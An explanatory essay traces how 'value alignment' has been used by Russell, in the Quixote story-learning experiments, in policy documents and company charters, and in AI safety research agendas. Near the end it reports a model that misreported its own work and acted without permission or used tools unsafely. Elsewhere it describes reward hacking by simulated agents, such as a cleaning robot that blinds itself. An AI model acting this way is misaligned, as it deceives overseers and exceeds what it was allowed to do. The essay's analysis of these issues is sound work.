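The idea that alignment means installing a moral code comes largely from the word "value". In everyday speech, a person's values are the principles they use to settle moral questions, but Russell used the word in its technical sense, to mean how desirable something is. In his 2019 book he wrote that he just wanted machines to "give me the right pizza" and not accidentally destroy the human race.

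Russell later sent this passage to Noema, whose editor, Nathan Gardels, had written an essay about alignment and the Tower of Babel. Gardels argued that people have never agreed on one idea of the good life, so AI has no single set of values to align with. Russell replied that he knew of no one in alignment research who thought it did.

In the book, Russell lists "Whose values are you going to put in?" among the questions that come from the first and most common misunderstanding of his proposal. He answers that nobody should put any in, because getting them exactly right is so difficult and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. A machine should instead learn to predict which life each person would prefer, and treat its predictions as uncertain and incomplete. In principle, it could keep a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth. Russell thought this was a reasonable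 expectation because Facebook already maintained more than two billion profiles, but predicting which life someone would choose is very different from predicting which advertisement they will click on.

Russell also denied that machines need "ethics" to resolve moral dilemmas. The survival of the human race is not a dilemma, because a dilemma has good arguments on both sides. He thought machines could get most dilemmas wrong without catastrophe, though it is unclear what a wrong answer to a dilemma would be. To avoid the confusion, he recommended the term "human preferences" instead of "human values".

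It was good advice, but his earlier writing had contributed a lot to the confusion. He ended his 2015 answer on Edge by writing that the new goal for AI "turns moral philosophy into a key industry sector", and that the results could be "quite instructive for the human race". His FLI project had "Moral Metareasoning" in its title. A journalist could reasonably have concluded from all this that value alignment was about morality.

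Some of FLI's other grantees did work on machine morality. Vincent Conitzer's team at Duke University planned to build a system that makes moral judgements by considering rights, family roles, past promises and people's motives as well as consequences. Academic writers also kept mixing the two senses. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, describes the problem as aligning the "values" of artificial systems, meaning their objective functions, with "the values of humanity", where the word perhaps has its ordinary sense.

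### A program that learned from stories

In February 2016, newspapers and websites reported that robots were learning right from wrong from children's stories. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology had developed the system, called Quixote. In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, they described a value-aligned agent as one that "can only pursue goals that are beneficial to humans". Riedl and Harrison argued that a machine should learn values because programmers can't list everything that might harm people, and that it could do so by reading stories.

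Quixote works in four steps:

1. People write short stories about the same task. The program groups sentences with similar meanings into "events" and throws away sentences that fit no group.
2. It works out which events have to come before others, and which never occur in the same story.
3. It arranges all the acceptable sequences of events as a branching tree.
4. An agent in a simulated world learns by trial and error, and earns points whenever it does something that takes it to the next event on a branch.

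The tree also gives the agent a memory. Without one, an agent that earned points for entering a building could go in and out forever. The critics at Tufts University argued that learned rewards can't capture rules about the past, but Quixote had already partly dealt with this weakness.

In *Towards Learning From Stories* (2016), Harrison and Riedl tested the approach in a small simulated world containing a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent must bring home medicine, preferably a strong drug that requires money and a prescription. An agent that earns points only for getting the drug will steal it, because that takes the fewest steps.

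In the test, each new story event was worth 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that include it, so an event in half of the stories earned 5. Every other state subtracted a point. If stealing the drug takes 10 moves, none of them in any story, the thief scores −10. If an honest trip takes 30 moves, and six of them are story events worth 8 points each, the agent scores 48 − 24 = 24.

After 200,000 practice runs, the agent never stole. It had learned to be examined at the clinic, withdraw money from the bank, and pay for the strong drug. A quarter of examinations produced no prescription, and the agent then tried the doctor's office. If that also failed, as would happen once in 16 trips, it bought a weaker drug that needs no prescription.

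For this test, though, Harrison and Riedl drew the diagram of events by hand, without any written stories to work from. It produced 213 acceptable stories, none of which included a theft. The test therefore showed that points can keep an agent to an approved script, but not that a machine could find such a script in literature or that the agent had any idea why theft is wrong.

Another experiment shows the limits more clearly. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, did use stories written by online workers, and the task was a bank robbery. They wanted to help people who can't program create believable video game characters. Without the stories, an agent that earned points when the robber escaped with the money had him walk in, open the cash register, take the money and leave. Harrison and Riedl counted this as a failure because in every story the robber has to deal with the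 bank teller or the police.

So the same method that kept the agent honest at the pharmacy was supposed to produce a more convincing robbery at the bank. Quixote learns what usually happens in the stories it is given. Whether it then behaves well depends on who chooses the stories, and partly on technical settings. When Harrison and Riedl required a closer match between sentences in the stories and actions in the simulated bank, the number of acceptable plots fell from 2,936 to 3.

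### From the pharmacy to "right from wrong"

Press accounts of Quixote repeated one or both misreadings. In *Worried about killer robots?* (2016), the World Economic Forum answered that children's stories "can teach them right from wrong". The Next Web's *Researchers are teaching robots to be good* (2016) and Popular Science's *How Can We Teach Morals To Robots?* left out killer robots but still presented the research as teaching machines morals.

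The experiments used simulated characters, not robots. The stories weren't fables or novels, which Riedl had explained in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (2016) would be difficult because authors leave out whatever readers already know. A news report of a bank robbery describes what made that robbery unusual, so a machine that read a thousand reports might never learn what all robberies have in common. Riedl therefore preferred to pay people to write typical stories, though he thought some children's books would help, such as those that prepare a child for a first visit to the doctor.

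Most of the exaggeration began at the university. Georgia Tech's press release, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), opens with fears that robots might "soon choose to harm humans" and the question of how they can learn ethical behaviour. It quotes Riedl on the fables and novels that teach children how to behave, and describing Quixote as "a primitive first step toward general moral reasoning in AI". A reporter who wrote that robots were learning morals from stories was summarising the press release fairly. The Next Web even included the researchers' warnings that the method suited only machines with a limited range of tasks and might not prevent all harm.

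The press accounts are a less reliable guide to value alignment in general. Riedl wanted AI to "adopt the values of a particular society", which is close to giving it a local moral code. Russell's household robot, by contrast, learns that its owner likes coffee without coming to like coffee itself. A reader who knew about value alignment only from Quixote would reasonably have asked Russell whose values he planned to use.

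Riedl saw that this question applied to his own work. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Use of Machine Learning for Privacy Ethics*, he said that different cultures would need different agents, so somebody would have to decide what each one reads. He also thought it nearly impossible to guarantee that a machine would never harm anyone, and more reasonable to aim for machines that share our values and act on them. Later work in the same line has a more modest title, *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), and "norms" is the better word for what Quixote learned.

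### What is left of "whose values?"

Russell's answer works well for a robot with one owner. It works less well when the robot serves several people who want different things. Suppose three people share a house, and their robot knows exactly how much each of them would like two plans for running it:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 |
| Plan B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

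A robot that maximises the total chooses plan A, while one that puts the worst-off person first chooses plan B. The robot already knows everyone's preferences, but it still needs a rule for weighing them.

Even the total isn't purely a matter of fact, because somebody has to decide how to compare Cleo's satisfaction with Ana's. If you double both of Cleo's numbers, she makes the same choices as before, so the robot can't learn which numbers are right by watching her. But the totals are now 20 for plan A and 24 for plan B, so the robot switches plans.

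Russell rightly accepted in Noema that conflicting preferences require trade-offs, whether a machine, the United Nations or God makes the choice. As an example of how to make them, he described a simple utilitarian AI that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. It would respect Chinese preferences when it affected only Chinese people and American preferences when it affected only Americans. This answers the charge that he wanted to impose one culture's way of life on everyone, but adding up utilities is itself a moral rule, and many philosophers reject it.

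Russell didn't stick to the rule himself. He went on to say that, by and large, if someone's religion requires killing you, your right to life trumps their belief "every time". Adding up preferences doesn't guarantee that. If a million believers would each gain one point from your death and you would lose 100,000, the total is higher if you are killed. Russell suggested that the right to life puts an upper limit on the weight of such beliefs, but a limit for each believer doesn't help if there are enough believers. To protect you every time, someone has to give the machine a moral principle, either that it must ignore certain preferences or that no total can outweigh your life.

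In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argues that technical and moral questions are connected. He rejects what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can first solve the technical problem and then load whatever values people choose, because the methods might limit which values people can choose. A reinforcement learning agent maximises total reward over time, roughly as utilitarians think people should maximise total happiness. It is less obvious how to make such an agent respect rights, which are supposed to hold even when breaking them would produce a better total.

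For example, engineers could penalize a machine 1,000 points for violating someone's privacy. The machine would still violate privacy whenever the expected gain exceeded 1,000 points. They could make the penalty infinite, but almost any action has some tiny chance of revealing something private, so the machine might never act. Engineers can also write the right to privacy into the system as a separate constraint. Gabriel replied that the most promising version of this approach requires engineers to specify the constraint completely in advance, and that even then the machine tends to satisfy it only approximately.

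He claimed only that the methods "may influence" which values people can encode. This seems right, but part of his evidence is out of date. He pointed out that some moral theories require an agent to understand what a reason is, which most AI systems in 2020 could not do. Today's language models can discuss reasons at length, so that obstacle is now much smaller.

Gabriel's argument about learning from behaviour has held up better. Designers still make moral choices when they build a machine that learns what people value by watching them, because they have to decide whom it watches and whether to leave out people whose behaviour is plainly unethical. Facts about what people do also can't establish what they ought to do, because people can be mistaken. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) had already raised this problem in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, and complained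 that researchers worked on the "A" in "value alignment" and neglected the "V".

Gabriel thought the main task was to find fair principles that people could endorse despite their different moral beliefs, not for philosophers to find the true morality and hand it to engineers. So he too rejected installing one group's moral code. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), Gabriel and Ghazavi add that most technical discussion is about one person and one agent, as the cooperative game was, and that alignment with a whole society also needs serious thought.

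Russell comes closest to a reply when he remarks that machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without causing a catastrophe. Gabriel allows for this position by distinguishing minimal alignment, which means tying AI to some plausible version of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, from maximal alignment, which means finding the best values for a whole society. Nearly everyone prefers not to be killed, so a machine can learn that much without settling how to weigh Ana's wishes against Cleo's. If the aim is to prevent extinction, "whose values?" is mostly a distraction, and Russell had reason to be impatient with it. But he had also promised machines that would satisfy everyday preferences, such as bringing people the right pizza, and the question matters when those preferences conflict.

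Critics and confused reporters raised the question, but so did Conn, who asked readers on FLI's own website in February 2017 how AI could align with everyone in the world at once, and "How do we go about agreeing on human values".

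## The phrase in principles, government plans and company policy

By the time Conn asked FLI's readers how people could agree on human values, "value alignment" had already reached official documents, which used it in three senses. In the technical sense, which is close to Russell's, the objective a machine pursues matches what people intend. In the social sense, a machine follows the norms of the community it works in. In the organisational sense, a machine or project is consistent with the written values of a company or similar body. The documents rarely distinguished these senses, and some used all three.

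### Two sentences in an American research plan

The National Science and Technology Council (2016), which coordinates science policy across the US government, used the phrase that October in *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. The plan has seven strategies for federally funded research. The fourth, on safety and security, ends with a passage under the heading "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". The passage is only two sentences long, and it concerns software that might one day make substantial changes to its own code. The council wanted research on four things:

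- systems that monitor themselves and check that they still behave in line with their designers' original goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- value learning, in which a system infers its users' values, goals or intentions
- "value frameworks" that provably survive when a system modifies itself

The council's request for proof is understandable. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of damaging a program's objective, the chance that the objective is still intact after 100 rewrites is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Tests of the original program would therefore reveal little about the latest version.

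The council used the phrase in a technical sense, and its list overlaps with MIRI's 2014 agenda and Bostrom's methods of control. But it applied the phrase only to machines that rewrite themselves. Earlier in the chapter, it listed "goal misspecification" among the difficulties of AI systems in general, because the goals people program may differ from those they intended. This is the problem in the vacuum cleaner example, and Russell would also have called it value alignment.

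In the plan's third strategy, the council asked for AI systems that "align with ethical, legal, and societal goals", using the social sense of "value alignment" but not the term itself. It quoted the FLI research priorities on the need to decide what good behaviour means in each area. It also described a design in which a second program judges whether each action of the first is legal and ethical, citing a paper co-written by Oren Etzioni. The plan therefore drew on work by both the best-known critic of the AI warnings and the people he criticised.

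The council thanked Hector Munoz-Avila, a contact for the NSF letter of 2015, for helping with the plan. Russell's ideas may have reached the council through him, though the plan also cites Russell's work directly. Nobody has recorded who wrote the heading.

The US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, more than 150 times what FLI gave its 37 teams. Even a small share of that would have greatly changed the field, but the plan set priorities without setting budgets. Its two formal recommendations were to develop a framework for carrying it out and to study the supply of AI researchers.

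It also attracted less press than a companion report released with it, according to CRA (2016), an association of computing researchers. In the companion report, the council's Committee on Technology judged that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", a passage that appears in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The committee reasoned that governments should adopt almost the same near-term policies whether or not the concerns were justified. It still favoured research on longer-term problems, so the two documents are compatible.

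### The engineers' draft

Two months later, IEEE, a professional association with more than 400,000 members, many of them engineers, released a draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) for public comment. More than a hundred people contributed to it. They wanted AI to be "aligned to humans in terms of our moral values and ethical principles". The committee on embedding values wrote that the values to build in are mostly specific to particular communities and tasks. It had something more local in mind than the moral code that Russell didn't want anyone to install, though the quoted wording sounds similar.

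The committee proposed that designers identify a community's norms, implement them in the machine, and then evaluate how well the machine's norms match the community's. For a robot that delivers medicine on a hospital ward, designers might find that staff lower their voices at night, program the robot to stop making announcements after nine o'clock, and later ask nurses and patients whether its behavior suits the ward. The committee expected norms to conflict, a problem it called "moral overload". For example, the robot might have to choose between staying quiet and warning a patient who is about to walk into it.

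The committee's list of issues included "Third-party evaluation of AIS's value alignment" (AIS stands for autonomous intelligent systems). If value alignment is meant in the social sense, outsiders can do at least part of this evaluation by watching what the robot does. If it is meant in the technical sense, they also need to know the robot's objective, because a robot with a bad objective may behave perfectly on every ward where it has been tested.

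A different IEEE committee, on advanced AI, addressed the technical problem, warning that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems get better at optimising complex objectives. A third committee, on economics, listed the media's misinterpretation of AI as an issue because it confuses the public. The draft therefore covered both the social and the technical problem, but in separate chapters by different committees.

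### The vote at Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its second large conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, California, and used it to write a set of principles. According to FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers collected opinions from published reports on AI, condensed them into a draft list, and surveyed the participants before they arrived. At the conference, small groups discussed the revised list and sometimes produced several competing versions of one principle. The organisers then asked all the participants which versions they supported and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% had endorsed. Gizmodo reported that the discussions were often contentious.

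Ninety per cent is a high bar, but it applied to each principle separately, so fewer than 90% of participants may have agreed with the whole list. If each of the 23 principles had exactly 90% support, the average participant would have not supported 2.3 of them, and nobody might have supported all 23. FLI had also invited the participants, so the vote is better evidence of what that group could accept than of what AI researchers in general thought.

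Under the principle called "Value Alignment", designers should build highly autonomous AI systems so that their "goals and behaviors can be assured to align with human values" for as long as they operate. The wording allows both the technical and the social sense, since "goals" suggests Russell's problem and "behaviors" would cover a robot that follows local customs. "Assured" is weaker than Russell's "provably" because a manufacturer can give assurances based on tests.

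Two researchers who signed the principles read the one on value alignment differently. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the cooperative game paper, gave the technical reading, saying that robots won't revolt but will "optimize whatever we tell them to do", so people have to tell them to optimise for the world they actually want. Francesca Rossi, by then at IBM, thought the principle was too narrow because it covered only highly autonomous systems. She argued that a person who makes the final decision with a machine's help also needs to be sure that the machine works with values aligned to their own.

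FLI placed the principle under "Ethics and Values", alongside privacy and responsibility, rather than under "longer-term issues". In the 2015 research priorities, Russell and colleagues had discussed aligning values as a long-term problem. The new placement made the principle look relevant to products already on sale, where Rossi wanted people to apply it, but it also encouraged people to see value alignment as a branch of ethics.

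A California resolution later reproduced the principle along with the rest of the list, according to the text on LegiScan, which tracks American bills. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) dates the proposal to June 2023 and lists the resolution as enacted on 30 November 2024. That was the last day of the state legislature's two-year session, when unfinished measures lapse, so the entry may be a mistake. Either way, a resolution of this kind expresses support and doesn't bind companies.

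### A value-aligned rival

OpenAI first published its charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). The company defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In the charter, it worried that the last stage of building AGI might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

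Here the phrase describes a group of people, whereas Christiano's definition of alignment from the same month was about a machine. A project with admirable values can still build a machine with a badly wrong objective, which is presumably why OpenAI made "safety-conscious" a separate condition.

OpenAI said, as an example, that the promise would typically apply when the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It gave no comparable test of the rival's values. "Value-aligned" most likely meant sharing OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity. But OpenAI would be the judge of that, and a company that wanted to go on competing could easily find fault with a competitor's values.

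*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), by OpenAI's chief executive, contains neither the adjective "value-aligned" nor the promise to stop competing with rivals. Altman wrote of the need for "great work on technical alignment" and expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Collaborating with rivals is a much weaker commitment than ceasing to compete with them. He also promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but he didn't mention the missing promise.

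### From hotel guests to human rights

IBM wrote *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* as a guide for designers of ordinary products. An early version lists five "focal areas", with value alignment second, after accountability. On its *Value alignment* web page, IBM tells designers to keep in mind "the norms and values of your user group". Its example is a voice-activated assistant for hotel rooms. The design team consults linguists so that the assistant can speak the guests' languages and respect their customs. While the assistant listens for its wake word, it deletes the recorded audio every five seconds.

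This is the social sense, but the organisational one appears on the same page. IBM suggests that teams needing a starting point use IBM's standards of corporate responsibility or their own employer's equivalent. A hotel chain's standards can conflict with its guests' norms. A chain that promises personal service has a reason to remember each guest's requests, but the guests may prefer that it remember nothing. IBM also notes that matching users' values can do harm, as when a political news feed shows people only what fits their beliefs.

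IBM thanks Rossi, among others, in a later edition of *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). By then IBM had replaced the heading "Value Alignment" with "Align with norms and values", which describes the advice more accurately.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Value Alignment* (2024) uses the phrase most broadly. The Forum wanted AI systems to be in harmony with "human values, ethical principles, societal norms and fundamental human rights". It recommended turning each value into a norm, the norm into a technical requirement, and the requirement into something people can check. For a credit-scoring system, fairness becomes a norm of non-discrimination, which requires varied training data and audits for bias. The company keeps checking the results after launch.

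The Forum's long list included inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had suggested as a starting point, among the technical tools. The Forum also wanted companies to change their policies and culture so that AI systems uphold "both internal values and societal ethical standards". Its use of "value alignment" therefore covers all three senses of the phrase.

The Forum's sources of values can conflict. They include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression, and national laws such as Thailand's ban on insulting the monarch. A chatbot in Bangkok that refuses to criticise the king complies with Thai law but arguably fails to respect the Declaration. The Forum ranked social norms below universal values and national law, but that ranking doesn't settle a conflict between those two.

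| Document | What should be aligned | With what | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| US research plan, 2016 | Software that modifies itself | Its designers' goals and users' values | Technical |
| IEEE draft, 2016 | Autonomous systems | The norms of a community | Mainly social |
| Asilomar principle, 2017 | Goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems | Human values | Technical or social |
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | A rival project | Probably OpenAI's mission | Organisational |
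| IBM guide | Products | Users' norms, with company standards as a start | Social and organisational |
| World Economic Forum paper, 2024 | AI systems and the companies that use them | Rights, laws, norms and company values | All three |

### One hiring tool, three verdicts

Suppose a company uses a program to shortlist applicants for sales jobs. The managers want the people who will sell the most in their first year, and the program predicts this accurately. Out of 100 men and 100 women, it shortlists 40 men and 20 women, because the company usually gives women smaller accounts, so they sell less. The company's published code promises to reward results.

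The program passes in the technical sense, since the managers wanted high first-year sales and that is what it looks for. In the social sense it fails. One of the measures the Forum recommends for credit scoring is the disparate impact ratio, which here is the share of women shortlisted divided by the share of men:

(20 / 100) / (40 / 100) = 0.5.

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. In the organisational sense the program passes, because it picks people by results. If the company also promises that a person will read every application, the program will fail, even though its code has not changed.

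The opposite combination is just as possible. Suppose another program shortlists 30 men and 30 women. The company's managers want customers who stay, but they set the program to select for high first-year sales because those are easy to count. One applicant would sell £500,000 of contracts by pressuring people, but 60% of that business would be gone a year later, leaving £200,000. A more honest applicant would sell £400,000 and lose 10%, leaving £360,000. The program ranks the first applicant higher. It treats men and women equally, but its objective is wrong in the same way as the vacuum cleaner's.

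You could object that the biased program should have failed the technical test too. Russell wanted machines to take account of everyone's preferences, including those of the women the program rejected, and on that view an objective that counts only the managers' wishes is a bad one. Gabriel and Ghazavi also treat fairer algorithms and AI safety as parts of one subject. This brings the technical and social senses closer, but they still differ. In a town where nearly everyone thinks selling is a man's job, the biased program would fit local norms well, and Russell would still have reason to call it misaligned.

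So a buyer learns very little when a supplier advertises a hiring tool as "value-aligned". The Forum's sensible remedy is for developers to document which values they considered, what tests they ran and where the system is suitable for use. But the Forum leaves open how much bias is acceptable, a question it thinks society has to settle.

### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Universities still teach the subject as value alignment. *Value Alignment* (Hu, 2026), a set of slides for Stanford's reinforcement learning course, defines it as the task of building AI agents that do "what we really want them to do". Hu explains that this could mean what users intend, what they prefer or what is in their interest. These can differ when, for example, someone shows a chatbot a bad business plan. The person intends to get an honest opinion, would prefer praise, and would benefit most from being talked out of the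 plan.

Hu then adds a fourth reading, that an aligned agent does what is morally right, because the first three leave out everyone except the user. Hu's example is personal agents that buy concert tickets. Each may do what its owner wants, but if everybody has one, the agents compete faster and prices can spike. None of the four readings defines alignment as agreement with a company's stated values. The slides also include the paperclip machine, more than two decades after Bostrom described it.

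Governments that fund this research now tend to call it "alignment" rather than "value alignment." In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million research fund called the Alignment Project. NSF had invited related work in 2015 without using either phrase.

AI companies now treat alignment as something to test before they use a model. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI described "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", which means its staff can't use such a model until the evaluation is complete. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explained misalignment in half a sentence, as "when AI goes against intended goals".

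The next month OpenAI cancelled the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had done badly on tests of alignment, meaning how closely a model follows "what humans would like it to do". The model wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

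Reuters picked up the story, and the headline in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) uses "safety" where Zeff's article uses "alignment". So "alignment" was familiar enough for a business newspaper to use, but Zeff still explained it, and headline writers still preferred the plainer term. Zeff kept some of the old imagery, describing a summer of reports about AI systems "going rogue", but also told readers what the model had done wrong, which most reports of Hawking's and Musk's warnings could not do.

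"Value alignment" has survived mainly in teaching, academic papers and guidance on ethics. IBM still uses both terms. *What is AI ethics?* (Clark and Kosinski, 2021, updated April 2026) lists "value alignment" as an ethical issue alongside fairness and privacy, while *What is AI alignment?* (Jonker and Gomstyn) uses the shorter term for the process of "encoding human values and goals into AI models". In company safety policies and in the news, "alignment" now usually appears alone. The shorter term is less likely to make readers think of a moral code, but Zeff's definition, "what humans would like it to do", still doesn't specify which humans.

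## Whether the coverage shaped what researchers worked on

Hawking's and Musk's warnings made headlines in 2014. Less than two years later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out a research agenda on the subject, written by people at Google, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. It is tempting to conclude that the headlines led to the research. For that to be true, four things must have happened:

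1. The warnings drew more attention to the dangers of AI.
2. The attention brought in money and people.
3. The money and people produced work that nobody would have done otherwise.
4. The way the press framed the danger affected which problems researchers chose.

There are documents for parts of this chain. Much of the rest is an inference from the order in which things happened.

### Attention, money and people

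Attention grew, though Fast and Horvitz found that coverage of AI had been rising since 2009, well before the warnings. By 2016 many researchers took the risks seriously. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes a survey from that year of people who had published at a leading machine learning conference. Among respondents, 48% thought society should give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks, and 12% thought it should give less. But a single survey can't show whether the press had changed researchers' views.

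Musk's $10 million donation is the clearest case of funding that followed the warnings, but he had issued some of them himself, so news reports about them can't have convinced him. The publicity may have persuaded other donors, though this is a guess.

Open Philanthropy came closest to linking the press with government research. In its review of the FLI grants, it suggested that a DARPA programme on "explainable artificial intelligence" might be related to the interest and press around FLI's call, but said it had no specific information about a causal connection. Stronger evidence links the NSF letter to FLI's open letter rather than to newspaper coverage.

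Open Philanthropy guessed, with low confidence, that nine promising projects funded by the grants were unlikely to have happened without the call. That guess is about the effect of the money, not of the press coverage.

Sociologists and other scholars have studied how people entered the field. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four places where it forms: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography based on observing these sites, and notes its finding that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation.

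The press is not one of the four sites. Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* there, follows debates on online forums, and ends up building language models at a technology company. News coverage comes late in their account, after the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried had committed large sums to the community's causes in 2022. Their account suggests that the community influenced the press more than the reverse.

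That probably understates the influence of the earlier coverage. Some of those students may have heard of AI risk through Hawking, and a study of forums and prizes is poor evidence of what first interested people. It is better evidence of where they found research problems once they had arrived. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* likewise describes researchers building their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. Researchers in such a community can get problems from each other, so they have less need to look for them in newspapers.

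### Other causes at the same time

Amodei and colleagues attributed the growing interest in AI's effects on society to rapid progress in machine learning, citing computer vision, video games, self-driving cars and the board game Go. If they were right, the same progress could have produced both the headlines and the research. The headlines would still have come first, because a newspaper can print a story the next day and a research paper takes months.

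Their bibliography also includes work from before 2014, such as a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, Armstrong's 2010 report on making machines indifferent to certain events, and Dewey's 2011 paper on value learners. Several of these problems were therefore already in print when Hawking's first article appeared. None of the 170 entries is a news report, but this proves little because researchers seldom cite newspapers.

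Bostrom's book is harder to separate from the coverage. Musk recommended it on Twitter, so some researchers may have read it because of the publicity. Others would have read it anyway, and Bostrom's institute had been working on the subject for years.

The later growth of AI safety research fits progress in AI better than it fits the warnings of 2014. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. In 2020, only 34 papers were about AI safety, or 0.5% of that year's papers. The share was still 1.5% in 2023, then rose to 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025, after ChatGPT had made language models widely familiar. Their narrow definition of safety leaves out general work on reliability, and much early research never appeared at these conferences. Even so, if the 2014 coverage had redirected the field, there would probably have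 been more than 34 safety papers in 2020.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is the best place to look for an effect on the choice of problems, because Amodei and colleagues explained their choice and mentioned the public debate. They wrote about "accidents", which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by a wrong objective, a careless learning process or some other mistake in building a machine learning system. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office cleaning robot:

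| Problem | What goes wrong | The robot's mistake or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective ignores part of the surroundings | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | The objective has an easy solution that defeats its purpose | It switches off its vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking what people want is too expensive to do often | It must tell rubbish from a lost phone without always asking |
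| Safe exploration | Trying things out does damage | It puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | It uses office methods on a factory floor |

The first two are problems of value alignment in Russell's sense, because the robot scores well on an objective that its designers got wrong. The textbook vacuum cleaner is an example of reward hacking.

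What was new was the detail, which was enough for a graduate student to start work. Take side effects. Nobody can list everything a robot shouldn't break, so an obvious idea is to penalise all change:

score = task reward − λ × d(s, s₀).

Here s₀ is the state of the office at the start, s is its state now, d measures the difference between them, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Suppose λ is 1, a broken vase counts as a change of 5, and going straight through the vase saves time worth 2 points. The penalty is larger than the gain, so the robot goes round the vase. If a member of staff then comes in and moves some chairs, a change of 4, the robot loses 4 points for something it didn't do. It therefore has a reason to put the chairs back, or to keep people out.

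Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested comparing the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That removes the problem with the chairs, but doing nothing isn't always safe. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. They also considered penalising a robot's influence over its surroundings, but pointed out that one standard measure of influence would count a button that cuts the power to a million houses as a single bit, the smallest unit of information.

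### Why they wrote about accidents

Amodei and colleagues wrote that public discussion of accidents had highlighted extreme scenarios such as superintelligent agents with the wrong objective. They thought people could discuss accidents productively without these scenarios, and that including them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". On this point they cited the critics Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, who had both written responses to Bostrom.

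This is the most direct evidence that the public debate affected a research agenda, and the effect was to put researchers off. But they cited Bostrom's book as the source of the extreme scenarios. They may also have had newspapers in mind, but didn't mention any.

The word "accidents" suited the purpose of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Nobody intends an accident, so the word excludes both evil machines and deliberate misuse by people, which the paper lists separately as "abuse". Accidents can also be small, and engineers in every field try to prevent them. Amodei and colleagues noted that public discussions often called this work "AI safety", and they kept that name in the title.

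In 2020, Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. They gave four possible reasons for such caution, one of which was that media reports had relied on science fiction, "a deterrent for some academics". The other three had little to do with the press. Existential safety involves too many people for one researcher to pursue alone, computer scientists were not used to writing about the possible harm of their work, and most of the relevant research also applied to smaller problems, which made it easier to explain. Critch and Krueger did not say how much each reason mattered.

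The press coverage probably gave Amodei and colleagues one more reason to be modest in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), but it is unlikely to have been the main one. They said they wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today", and they would probably have wanted that without the coverage, because machine learning is an experimental field. A researcher could build a simulated office with a vase in it and see what happened, but in 2016 nobody could run an experiment on a superintelligence.

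The link to Musk's money is easier to document. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges an FLI grant that supported Christiano, one of its six authors. Steinhardt, another author, also had an FLI grant, and Amodei had sat on FLI's selection panel. But the money went to people who were already interested in the subject. Steinhardt posted an essay on the safety of AI systems on 24 June 2015, a week before FLI announced the winners, and Christiano was writing his blog on AI control that year. The paper says that both men's posts inspired parts of it.

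The modest approach lasted. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review, found a "vast array" of work on practical problems with current systems. It also warned that tying safety to existential risk could exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons and create resistance among people who reject predictions of existential risk. Silva and Oduro found that 72% of safety papers were about how models work internally, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. Only 28 of 2,182 were about scheming, biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, or controlling AI systems that might resist.

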